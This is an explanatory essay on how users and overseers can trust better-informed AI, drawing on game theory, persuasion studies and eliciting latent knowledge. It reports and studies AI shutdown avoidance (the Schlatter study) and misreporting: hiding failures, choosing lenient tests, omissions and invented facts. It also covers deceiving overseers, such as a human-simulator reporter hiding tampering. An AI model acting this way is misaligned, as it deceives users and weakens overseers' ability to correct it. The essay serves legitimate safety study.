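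An assistant may also interfere to find out what its user wants. In another example, a user is choosing between two computers without specialised graphics chips, and the assistant will later have to choose a computer for the user. To learn whether the user prefers machines with such chips, the assistant can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and watch which one the user picks. This seems much harder to defend than a shortened list, because the user makes a real choice based on a false description. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" on the grounds that someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but few real users would know the policy. This kind of interference is unnecessary if the assistant and user can communicate freely.

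The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual page shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose less reliably when less is at stake. With β = 1 in the formula used earlier for evaluators' preferences, someone who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. Someone who reads the manual picks it almost every time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should therefore show the summary, although the difference is small and depends on this model of human error.

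Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of one quality that the person could see and another that the AI might see. The AI could hide products but not describe them. When the AI had seen none of the qualities it might see, hiding products only made the result worse. The more of them it had seen, the more products it was worth hiding. If the person chose almost at random, the best policy was for the AI to hide four of the five products, effectively making the choice itself, even when it had less information than the person.

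A shared goal can also lead an assistant to reveal failures that RLHF might train it to hide. Suppose an installation works half the time on a computer that keeps no log. The user can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user skips it and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares the user's goal therefore turns logging on. It has nothing to gain by interfering because it has no private information.

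Most of the reasons for interference would disappear if messages took no time to read and users always understood them. Neither is true in practice, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users. They note that several assistants already search the web and return only a summary.

### The warning that an operator ignores

An AI that asks for permission may still get the wrong answer if the person doesn't recognise the question as a warning. In Tong's version of the earlier warehouse example, the robot can tell that the shelf bracket is failing, while the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of it. With the same values as before (+430 for a sound bracket, −840 for a failing one), the operator expects the retrieval to be worth +49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. The robot expects that asking would lower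 the value by 100 without changing her decision, so it goes ahead without asking and probably brings down the stack.

When the robot asked, the operator would stop the retrieval if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Her estimate before being asked can stay at 30%. If she and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has found a hazard, the question raises her estimate to 100%, and she stops the retrieval.

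Tong calculates the gain from this understanding by assuming that the robot assigns a 50% chance to the operator wanting to stop a hazardous retrieval. Asking when there is a hazard then gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Hazards occur 30% of the time, so the gain over never asking is 0.3 × 320 = 96 per retrieval. If only 1% of brackets were failing, the gain would drop to 3.2, but the robot should still ask whenever it found a failing one, because the decision depends only on whether the chance that the operator would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%.

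False alarms reduce this gain. Each one subtracts 100 for the question and, half the time, forfeits a retrieval worth 430, for an average loss of 315. If the robot also asked before 10% of safe retrievals, the gain would fall from 96 to about 74, and at 44% it would disappear. If the robot asked before every retrieval, its questions would carry no information. The operator would approve every retrieval, and the 100 for asking would lower the average value to her from +49 to −51. An approval prompt that appears before every command an AI agent runs has the same weakness.

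The operator might eventually learn from experience to intervene. In the example, 90% of hazardous retrievals end in a toppled stack or a dropped item. Neither happens with a sound bracket, so one accident is usually enough to teach her. The robot could also keep asking until she realises what its questions mean. Tong shows that asking repeatedly can be better than staying silent forever, but doesn't establish whether it is better than letting her learn from accidents.

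In Tong's model, the person can intervene only if the AI asks. This rule comes from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which neither side has private information. A real warehouse would normally have an emergency stop button, but it wouldn't help an operator who didn't know the bracket was failing.

### The case for deferring at a cost

All these models assume that the AI and the person want exactly the same thing, so when the AI bypasses the person, the person benefits on average. Developers can't make that assumption about a real system. Garber and colleagues warn that even the best strategy in their model may be undesirable, because the payoffs may leave out things that people care about.

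A small chance that the assistant has missed something important can outweigh the benefit of acting without permission. In the File Deletion Game, the optimal strategy beats always waiting by 0.75 per job. The assistant acts without asking in half of all jobs, so the benefit is 1.5 for each of those. If the code in 1% of those jobs deletes something the assistant didn't know was valuable, causing a loss of 150 that the user would have prevented, the expected loss is 1.5 per job, which cancels the benefit.

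An AI with a wrong idea of its user's goals can be just as confident as one with the right idea, so it couldn't avoid the mistake by calculating more carefully. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Ryan Carey that an AI can resist correction even inside an assistance game if it starts with wrong assumptions about a person's values or rationality. In the off-switch example, a robot that overestimates how often people err will stop consulting them too soon.

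Deference can instead be a rule that doesn't depend on the AI's estimate of its benefits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an AI five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that an AI with these goals always waits in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, whatever each side knows. In the File Deletion Game, always waiting would reduce the average payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the assistant couldn't describe its code. But Nayebi's version allows messages, and an assistant that waited and truthfully described its code would average 2.

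Deference doesn't guarantee a good result, since an AI that always waits for permission can still do harm every time if its overseer approves everything. Nayebi proves that the AI does no harm on average if switching it off is harmless and the overseer switches it off whenever the evidence suggests that the action is worse than stopping. This guarantee is modest, because an AI that never did anything would also meet it. The proof also assumes that asking has no downside, which isn't true in Tong's warehouse.

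### The case against

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. People should therefore lose more from obedience as AI systems get better at understanding them. But the robot does worse if it is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational the person is. The paper concludes that robots might sometimes disobey but should err on the side of obedience.

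In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that some methods for making AI systems accept shutdown impose a heavy "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and he questions whether the danger justifies it. One method trains an agent to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that it has no reason to prolong its operation. Such an agent will choose at random between a short run and a long one, even if it could achieve far more in the long one. This loss is serious, but it is specific to that method. An agent that waits for an answer doesn't have to be indifferent to how much it achieves.

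Thorstad also argues that an AI with any concern for people would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that something is badly wrong. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which is weakest where the gap in knowledge is largest. An AI that believes it already knows everything its user knows will learn nothing from the request, and may conclude that the user has misunderstood. People know their own preferences, so the AI should still learn something from the request unless it is overconfident about those too. Thorstad adds that an AI might object to disobedience as such, which would avoid the problem, but developers would then have to train it to have something close to Nayebi's first priority.

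Experimental evidence that AI systems resist shutdown is limited. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued to answer questions 88–95% of the time. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad reasonably objects that the task was harmless, so the study shows little about what a model would do in a catastrophe. The study does show that a model in the middle of a task may work around a shutdown that nobody has clearly told it to accept.

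### Waiting for permission and obeying an order to stop

Part of the disagreement arises because the off-switch models treat acting without permission and disabling the switch as the same move, but an AI can start work without asking and still stop when told to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out requirements for stopping when told. Blocking a shutdown that a person has ordered should never be the AI's best option, nor should causing one that nobody has ordered.

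Letting the user stop the assistant can even improve the result. Suppose the assistant in the File Deletion Game runs legacy code without asking, but the user has a moment to stop it first. A user who knows the assistant's strategy can infer that the code is legacy because the assistant didn't ask. Users with version 1.0 let it run and users with version 2.0 stop it, which raises the average payoff from 7/4 to 2.

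This suggests letting an AI act without permission when mistakes are small and reversible, requiring it to wait when they aren't, and requiring it to obey an order to stop in either case. Obeying would still sometimes do harm, such as when a worried user interrupts a database repair halfway through. But an AI that refused such orders only when it was sure it knew better would also refuse them when it was sure but wrong, and a user who knows less than the AI often couldn't tell whether it was right.

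## When can a person believe what a better-informed AI says?

A user who can't tell whether an AI is right can ask it to explain itself, but then has to decide whether to believe the explanation. In the off-switch models, the AI and the user shared a goal, so the user could believe the AI, and one short message about the code was enough for a good decision. But many AI systems give advice on behalf of someone else, such as a shop, an insurer or a platform that earns more when people stay longer. Economists have found that what a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker with different aims depends largely on what the listener can check.

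### Advice that nobody can check

Cheap talk is communication that the listener can't verify and that doesn't itself make the speaker worse off. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model. Suppose a cloud-computing company's AI assistant advises a customer on how many servers to rent. The customer needs between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely, and only the assistant knows the number. The customer's loss is the square of the difference between the number rented and the number needed. The assistant does best if the customer rents 5 more than they need, and its loss is the square of the difference between the number rented and that target.

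The customer can't trust an exact report here. If the customer believed every number, the assistant would report 45 when the need was 40. A customer who expected this would subtract 5, so the assistant would add 10 instead, and so on.

Vague reports can be credible. If the assistant can say only "few", "some" or "many", with cut-offs at 13.3 and 46.7, the customer rents the middle of the reported range, which is 6.7, 30 or 73.3. When the need is exactly 13.3, the assistant's target is 18.3, halfway between 6.7 and 30, so it is indifferent between "few" and "some". It prefers "few" for any smaller need and "some" for a slightly larger one, so it has no reason to misreport.

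The general rule comes from the same calculation on a scale from 0 to 1, where b is the speaker's bias. At a cut-off t, the speaker's target t + b has to lie halfway between the listener's two responses. If the range below t has length ℓ₁ and the one above has length ℓ₂, the responses are t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the lengths add up to 1 when

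Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

The lowest range must have positive length, so N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. When b is 0.25 or more, not even two different messages are possible, and the customer learns nothing from what the assistant says.

Both sides lose from this. The customer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 29 servers without advice and 13 with three messages, and would be zero if the customer could trust the assistant to report the exact need. The assistant would also gain by proving its honesty, if it could, because its average loss would fall from 184 with three messages to 25 with exact reports that the customer believed.

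In this model, information is lost because the assistant and the customer have different aims, and the loss depends on how large that difference is relative to the customer's uncertainty. The assistant's superior knowledge does no damage. If b were 0, the assistant could know everything and the customer nothing, and the customer could still believe every report. A larger knowledge gap can even make the advice more detailed. If the need could be anything from 0 to 1,000 servers and the assistant still wanted 5 extra, b would be 0.005. Ten messages would then work, cutting the customer's typical error from 289 servers to 41. But a customer who already knew the need to within a range of 20 would face b = 0.25 and learn nothing.

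The model assumes that customers know the assistant's bias. A customer who took the assistant's figures literally would rent 5 servers too many. The economist Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that distrust can also sustain itself. If the listener ignores everything the speaker says, the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, so the listener is right to ignore it.

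A biased speaker can still be credible on a question where it has nothing to gain. In an example from the same lecture, a seller has two products, each worth somewhere between 0 and 1 to the buyer. The seller wants to make a sale but gains the same from either product, so it can credibly say which is better. The better product is worth 2/3 on average, so the buyer buys with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and both gain. A shopping assistant with a flat commission could be useful in the same way. If one product paid a higher commission, the assistant's recommendation would be less useful.

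### What silence tells the listener

Some statements come with proof, such as a test result or a signed document, which a speaker can withhold but can't falsify. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that this can be enough to lead the speaker to disclose everything, and Sanford Grossman reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

If sellers' products had test scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers treated a missing score as the average, 50, every seller with a higher score would publish it. The remaining sellers' scores would then average 25, so buyers would lower their estimate, and sellers with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too. This would continue until only a seller with a score of zero had nothing to gain by publishing. Milgrom's buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that a seller withholds only very bad news, so the seller's best response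 is to disclose everything.

The argument requires that the buyer can tell when a seller is withholding something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers nevertheless keep quiet. One reason is that shareholders may not know whether a manager has any news, so a manager who hides bad news can be mistaken for one who has none to report.

Let p be the probability that a seller has a test score at all. Sellers publish scores above some threshold x and hide the rest. At the threshold, publishing must be worth exactly as much as silence:

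x = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (x/100) × (x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × x/100].

The numerator sums over sellers without a score, who average 50, and sellers hiding one, who average x/2. If p is 0.9, the threshold is 24, so sellers hide about a quarter of the scores. The threshold rises to 41 if p is 0.5 and to 49 if p is 0.1.

A person who relies on an AI usually can't tell why its report doesn't mention something. Someone who asks an agent to review a company's accounts, for example, doesn't know which folders it opened or which calculations it ran. If the report doesn't mention a large debt, there may be no debt, the agent may not have looked, or it may have found the debt and left it out. More capable agents could make omissions more informative, because a user who knew that the agent had read everything could treat a missing answer as a sign of bad news. But that works only for questions the user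 has thought of, because people won't notice that a report omits a risk they have never heard of.

### True statements chosen to persuade

A speaker can also influence what evidence there is to report. In the best-known example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results fully and truthfully.

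The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, but still gains nothing from it. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. After the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70 right verdicts.

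A more demanding judge would learn more. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of cases, and at least 90% of those convicted would be guilty. Many users set a lower bar with AI. A programmer who will release code that is more likely than not to work is like the original judge, and an AI agent that picks the tests is like the prosecutor. The agent can pick tests that all working programs and many broken ones pass, then truthfully report that the program passed them all.

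### What honesty has to include

The silent seller and the prosecutor never make a false statement, and even the cloud assistant's "many" is true, so a rule against lying doesn't protect a listener who can't check the facts. The models suggest what else an honest AI would have to do.

To be believed, a better-informed AI would have to avoid selective truth by describing its search as well as its findings. An agent that reviews accounts should list the folders it didn't open, so that the reader can tell whether it found no debts or didn't look for them. An agent that runs tests should report the ones that found no effect. If it runs 20 independent analyses of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a positive result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be positive. Reporting only the positive results would be accurate but would mislead almost any reader.

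An honest AI would also say how confident it is. If signing a sound contract gains a client £10,000 and signing a flawed one loses £90,000, the client should sign only if the chance of a flaw is below 10%. An AI that calls the contract "probably fine" could mean a 5% or a 30% chance of a flaw. At 5%, signing gains £5,000 on average, and at 30% it loses £20,000.

Another advantage of numbers like these is that a developer can check them in bulk. The client can't verify one estimate, but with the records of a thousand contracts, the developer can see whether about one in twenty of those given a 5% chance of a flaw had one. Passing this test isn't enough, because an AI that gave every contract the average rate of flaws would also pass without telling clients anything specific to their own contracts.

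The hardest requirement is to disclose whatever would change the listener's decision. An agent that has read 750,000 words can't disclose everything. A reasonable rule is to include a fact if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the gain from changing it, is worth more than the time it takes to read. A 2% chance of saving £10,000 is worth £200, which easily justifies a minute's reading. This rule usually favours disclosing the adviser's own interests, since a customer who learns that the assistant has an incentive to rent out more servers can allow for it.

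To apply the rule, the AI has to know what its user is deciding and what they care about, and it will sometimes leave out the wrong things in good faith. An AI's assurance that it has followed the rule is also cheap talk. A model that has learned to say what evaluators want to hear would give the same assurance. These requirements are therefore more useful to developers and auditors, who can compare an AI's reports with logs of its work, than to a user who has only the report. (Agreement theorems, which show when people who share honest beliefs must reach the same view, take this kind of honesty for granted.)

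### When disclosure helps an adversary

Full disclosure is also limited because the information may reach people who would misuse it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) starts with a chatbot that won't help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claims to expect such treatment and asks what to look out for, the chatbot lists the tactics. It can't distinguish targets from bullies, so it gives both the same information.

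Their October 2026 paper models this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both hear the AI's advice. One example has four equally likely situations, A to D. In A and B, only the defender's choice affects who wins, and in C and D, only the attacker's does. A player who knows the situation makes the winning choice, and one who doesn't is right half the time.

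| What the AI reveals to both | Defender wins in A and B | Defender wins in C and D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| everything | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A and B only | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Partial disclosure helps the defender a good deal, while full disclosure helps no more than silence does. The AI doesn't have to deceive anyone, because both players know the policy. When it names neither A nor B, they can infer that the situation is C or D, but not which. The defender would choose this policy in advance, which seems a fair test of whether an AI may honestly withhold information from its own user.

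In another of the paper's examples, the reasoning in Milgrom's argument hurts the person it should help. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker can't tell which, so it launches a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. If the defender has an AI that can prove the defender's strength and always does what is best for the defender at that moment, the AI reveals when the defender is strong. The attacker then gives up, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now interprets silence as weakness and responds with a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, so the defender would be better off with an AI that could commit to saying nothing.

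A gap in computation can cause the same problem. In almost all games of pure conflict, an attacker who learns the defender's best strategy can find their own best strategy just by solving a set of linear equations. An AI that publishes enough for every defender to find their best strategy therefore also helps attackers who couldn't have worked theirs out alone. Mattsson and colleagues point to screening users as one way to avoid this, and some developers already limit who can use their newest models.

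Real conflicts are rarely this pure, and both players in these games trust the AI completely. The examples show that full disclosure can be the wrong policy, but not how often it is.

### Do language models exploit a bias?

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in the role of the cloud company's assistant. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, was told its bias and how it would be scored, and wrote one message to a listener. The biases ranged from 0 to 0.12. The theory allows at most seven distinct messages at a bias of 0.01 and two at 0.12. The analysis covers more than 39,000 messages.

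Left to themselves, the models stated the number plus their own bias instead of becoming vague. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale of how much a message reveals, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, the models averaged 0.96 at the smallest positive bias and 0.82 at the largest, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 in theory. (These averages leave out one model that often ignored the required format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

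Some of the models could have been vague in the way the theory describes. When the instructions stated how many ranges were possible, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20–99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have worked out the cut-offs or remembered the formula from their training text, and the experiment doesn't show which.

This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. The listener was a statistical program that had learned from many pairs of messages and true numbers, so it could subtract the bias. Exaggerating therefore gained the models nothing, and being vague would have left them worse off than being open did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't show what the models would do where vagueness is to their advantage. A customer who consults an assistant once and takes its figure literally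 doesn't correct for the bias, and so rents 5 servers too many, the outcome the assistant's incentives favor.

A speaker that incurs a penalty for lying would also be expected to exaggerate by a constant amount. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Suppose the speaker wants the listener's estimate to exceed the truth by b, each lie carries a penalty of k times the square of its size, the listener knows this, and the scale has no upper end. The speaker then exaggerates by b/k, the point at which a slightly bigger lie would add as much penalty as benefit. The listener can subtract b/k and recover the truth. Training a model to dislike lying is a little like raising k, which would shrink the exaggeration even if the model's aims stayed the same.

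Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested five models in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales, where a speaker could gain by misleading a listener. The models played both roles. The listener could check some claims but not others, each check had a price, and speakers caught lying about a checkable fact received a penalty. The speakers switched between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out, depending on what the listener could verify.

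Models that did well as speakers often did worse as listeners. So a user who has one AI screen another's claims can't assume that a persuasive model is also a good judge of persuasion.

### Persuasion by volume

In most economic models, the listener can take in a message at once. A language model can produce hundreds of words in a second, and two large studies suggest this makes it more persuasive.

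Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. In the most persuasive versions, the difference was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

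Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than one point of persuasion. Supplying information worked much better. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, while one told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

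Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive versions of the experiment averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average version had 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

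The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Falsehood looks more like a by-product of making many claims than an effective tactic, although the number of false claims rose only slightly in this test.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) then compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in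 their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

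A debater could have looked up most of the facts in these arguments in advance. The AI's advantage was largely that it could find the relevant ones and write them down while the other person was still reading. Its ability to produce more facts in the same time is therefore part of the gap in computation, and the volume also makes it harder for the listener to check them. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes. Someone who spent three minutes checking each claim would need nearly two hours.

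The participants couldn't make up for this by intuition. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's information was false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Accuracy therefore depended on the model and its developer. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

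The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, and the coached debaters were just as persuasive with what must have been fewer than five, since coaching raised their count by 1.6, or 54%. The researchers limited length and speed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Long, fast messages may leave people less time to think of objections, or a long list of points may look like a strong case.

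The AI's effect also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to an AI every day, and nobody knows whether the effects accumulate.

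Both studies measured whether people changed their minds, but not whether the change was justified. Political questions have no agreed correct answer, and someone who moves 10 points after hearing ten relevant facts may be better informed. The fact-checks don't settle this either, because they don't cover what the AI left out. All 37 claims in a conversation could be true and still have been selected to support one side.

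The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, and their partners were paid strangers who communicated by typing. An assistant that answers a neutral question might be less one-sided, and people might resist more in person or trust a friend over a machine. Slowing an AI down removed its lead over the debaters, but it would also make the AI worse at explaining a contract to someone who needs to sign it that afternoon. Neither study gave participants a second AI to argue the other side. Doing so would have doubled their reading but might have exposed what the first AI left out.

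## Can people find out what an AI knows but does not say?

A second AI can point out what the first one left out only if it can find the same facts. Finding out what the first AI knows would be more direct. Paul Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. An overseer can reliably reward good behaviour only if it knows everything the AI knows about how good the AI's action is.

Christiano's example is plagiarism. Suppose an overseer scores an AI's original stories at 6 on average, and would score a story copied from a forgotten magazine at 9. The AI only has to remember one magazine, but the overseer would have to search everything ever printed to rule out copying. If the overseer catches 5% of copies and gives those a score of −F, copying scores 0.95 × 9 − 0.05F on average, so original work scores higher only if F exceeds 51. An overseer who knew what the AI knew would catch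 every copy, so a score of zero for copies would be enough.

An overseer may need more than superior intelligence to find out what an AI knows. jessicat's *Informed oversight* (2016) gives an example in which an AI fills in part of a Sudoku that has many solutions. A smarter overseer can solve the puzzle but probably won't find a solution that matches the AI's squares, so it can't tell whether one exists. In another example, the AI draws a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden message. According to a comment on Arbital's copy of the page, the AI can justify its Sudoku squares by showing the full solution, so an overseer can reward it for doing so. The comment adds that a short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it contains none, and an AI that hid a message has no reason to supply that proof.

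### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly or get it through transfer, in which a model that learns to answer questions people can check also correctly answers some that they can't. For example, a model trained to predict the next hour and the next day might also predict the next month correctly. What Alice will say is accessible, because people can wait and compare the prediction with her words. Her thoughts are probably inaccessible, because although a model may need to represent them to predict her words, training it to make those predictions doesn't teach it to describe her thoughts. Even if transfer worked, people might not be able to tell, because they would need to know the answer already to check it.

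Suppose Alice sends her manager cheerful emails while planning to resign. A model that predicts her emails well may represent her plan, since the plan explains why she no longer volunteers for next year's projects. Developers then train the model to answer "Is Alice happy in her job?" They can't check the answer, so they reward answers that sound plausible and fit the facts they can check.

A model could earn that reward by putting what it represents about Alice into words, or by predicting which answer the evaluator will believe. Predicting the evaluator may be simpler, because the model already predicts what people will say and the evaluator is another person, whereas describing Alice's thoughts requires something new. It also earns more reward when the truth sounds unlikely. Stricter checks don't necessarily help, because a capable model can predict those too. The reward depends on how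 things look to the evaluator, as it did for the assistant that learned to hide failed installations.

Christiano thinks this could leave people at a disadvantage against AI systems with other goals. A company that based every decision on easily measured numbers, such as this week's sales, would neglect its code, its customers' goodwill and its standing with regulators. People who could direct AI only towards accessible quantities would have the same problem, while an AI pursuing its own goal could use everything it knew. To compete, people need one particular quantity, human flourishing, to be accessible. The danger requires only that some long-term goal be accessible, provided that gaining influence would help achieve it. If 20 such goals each had an independent 10% chance of being accessible, the chance that at least one was would be 88%, compared with 10% for human flourishing.

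Those chances probably aren't independent, since a technique that made one goal accessible might work for flourishing too. Someone would also have to build an AI that pursued one of the other goals, deliberately or by accident. People may not need direct access to flourishing if an AI can learn to predict what they would conclude after thinking at length. The argument is a reason to look for ways to get at inaccessible information, but it doesn't establish how much people would lose without them.

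### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the problem into a specific challenge for researchers. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a planned series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a video they will like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some of them would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

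If the predictor correctly foresees that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has taken it, it must in some sense represent the tampering. Developers therefore add a reporter, which can read the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training:

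| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put (training case) | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view (training case) | "No" | "No" |
| A thief fakes the video, then takes it | "No" | "Yes" |

The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault or in a thief's bag. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe. If the people who label the training cases get 1% of them wrong, the human simulator scores 100% and the direct translator 99%, so training favours the simulator.

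Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by repeatedly proposing a training method and then trying to describe a case in which it fails. They begin by improving the training data, for which a person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the result truthfully. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, but an observer considers only three. A reporter that simulates this observer would miss most of the tampering and be penalized in training. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws would get a perfect score in training, but would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

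AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would make the simulated observer better informed. But training may find patterns that would take people and their assistants far more computation to discover by doing science. People could instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, if they could find it, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call this "ontology mismatch".

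Both reporters can give the same answers in training, so the remaining proposals penalize some feature of how a reporter works. Christiano and colleagues describe a way each of the first five proposals below could fail. The last comes from *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's discussion of proposals from a contest.

| Penalise reporters that | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still win |
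|---|---|---|
| are complex | It needs a dictionary, not a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor may be so detailed that the dictionary is longer than the model of a person |
| compute for a long time | It can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be quick compared with translating a huge predictor |
| rely on the predictor's last steps | The predictor locates the diamond before it predicts the video | The predictor may establish that nobody will notice a theft before it establishes whether one occurs |
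| work with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | The simulator can check which predictor it has and answer nonsensically with any other |
| contradict themselves across cases | It reports tampering whether or not people could see it | The simulator may learn to keep its story consistent |
| give predictable answers | Its answers vary with hidden facts | The simulator can choose at random among the possibilities that fit the video |

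These failures are possible but not necessarily likely. Christiano and colleagues say the argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and they think penalties on computation may still help if the training cases are hard enough.

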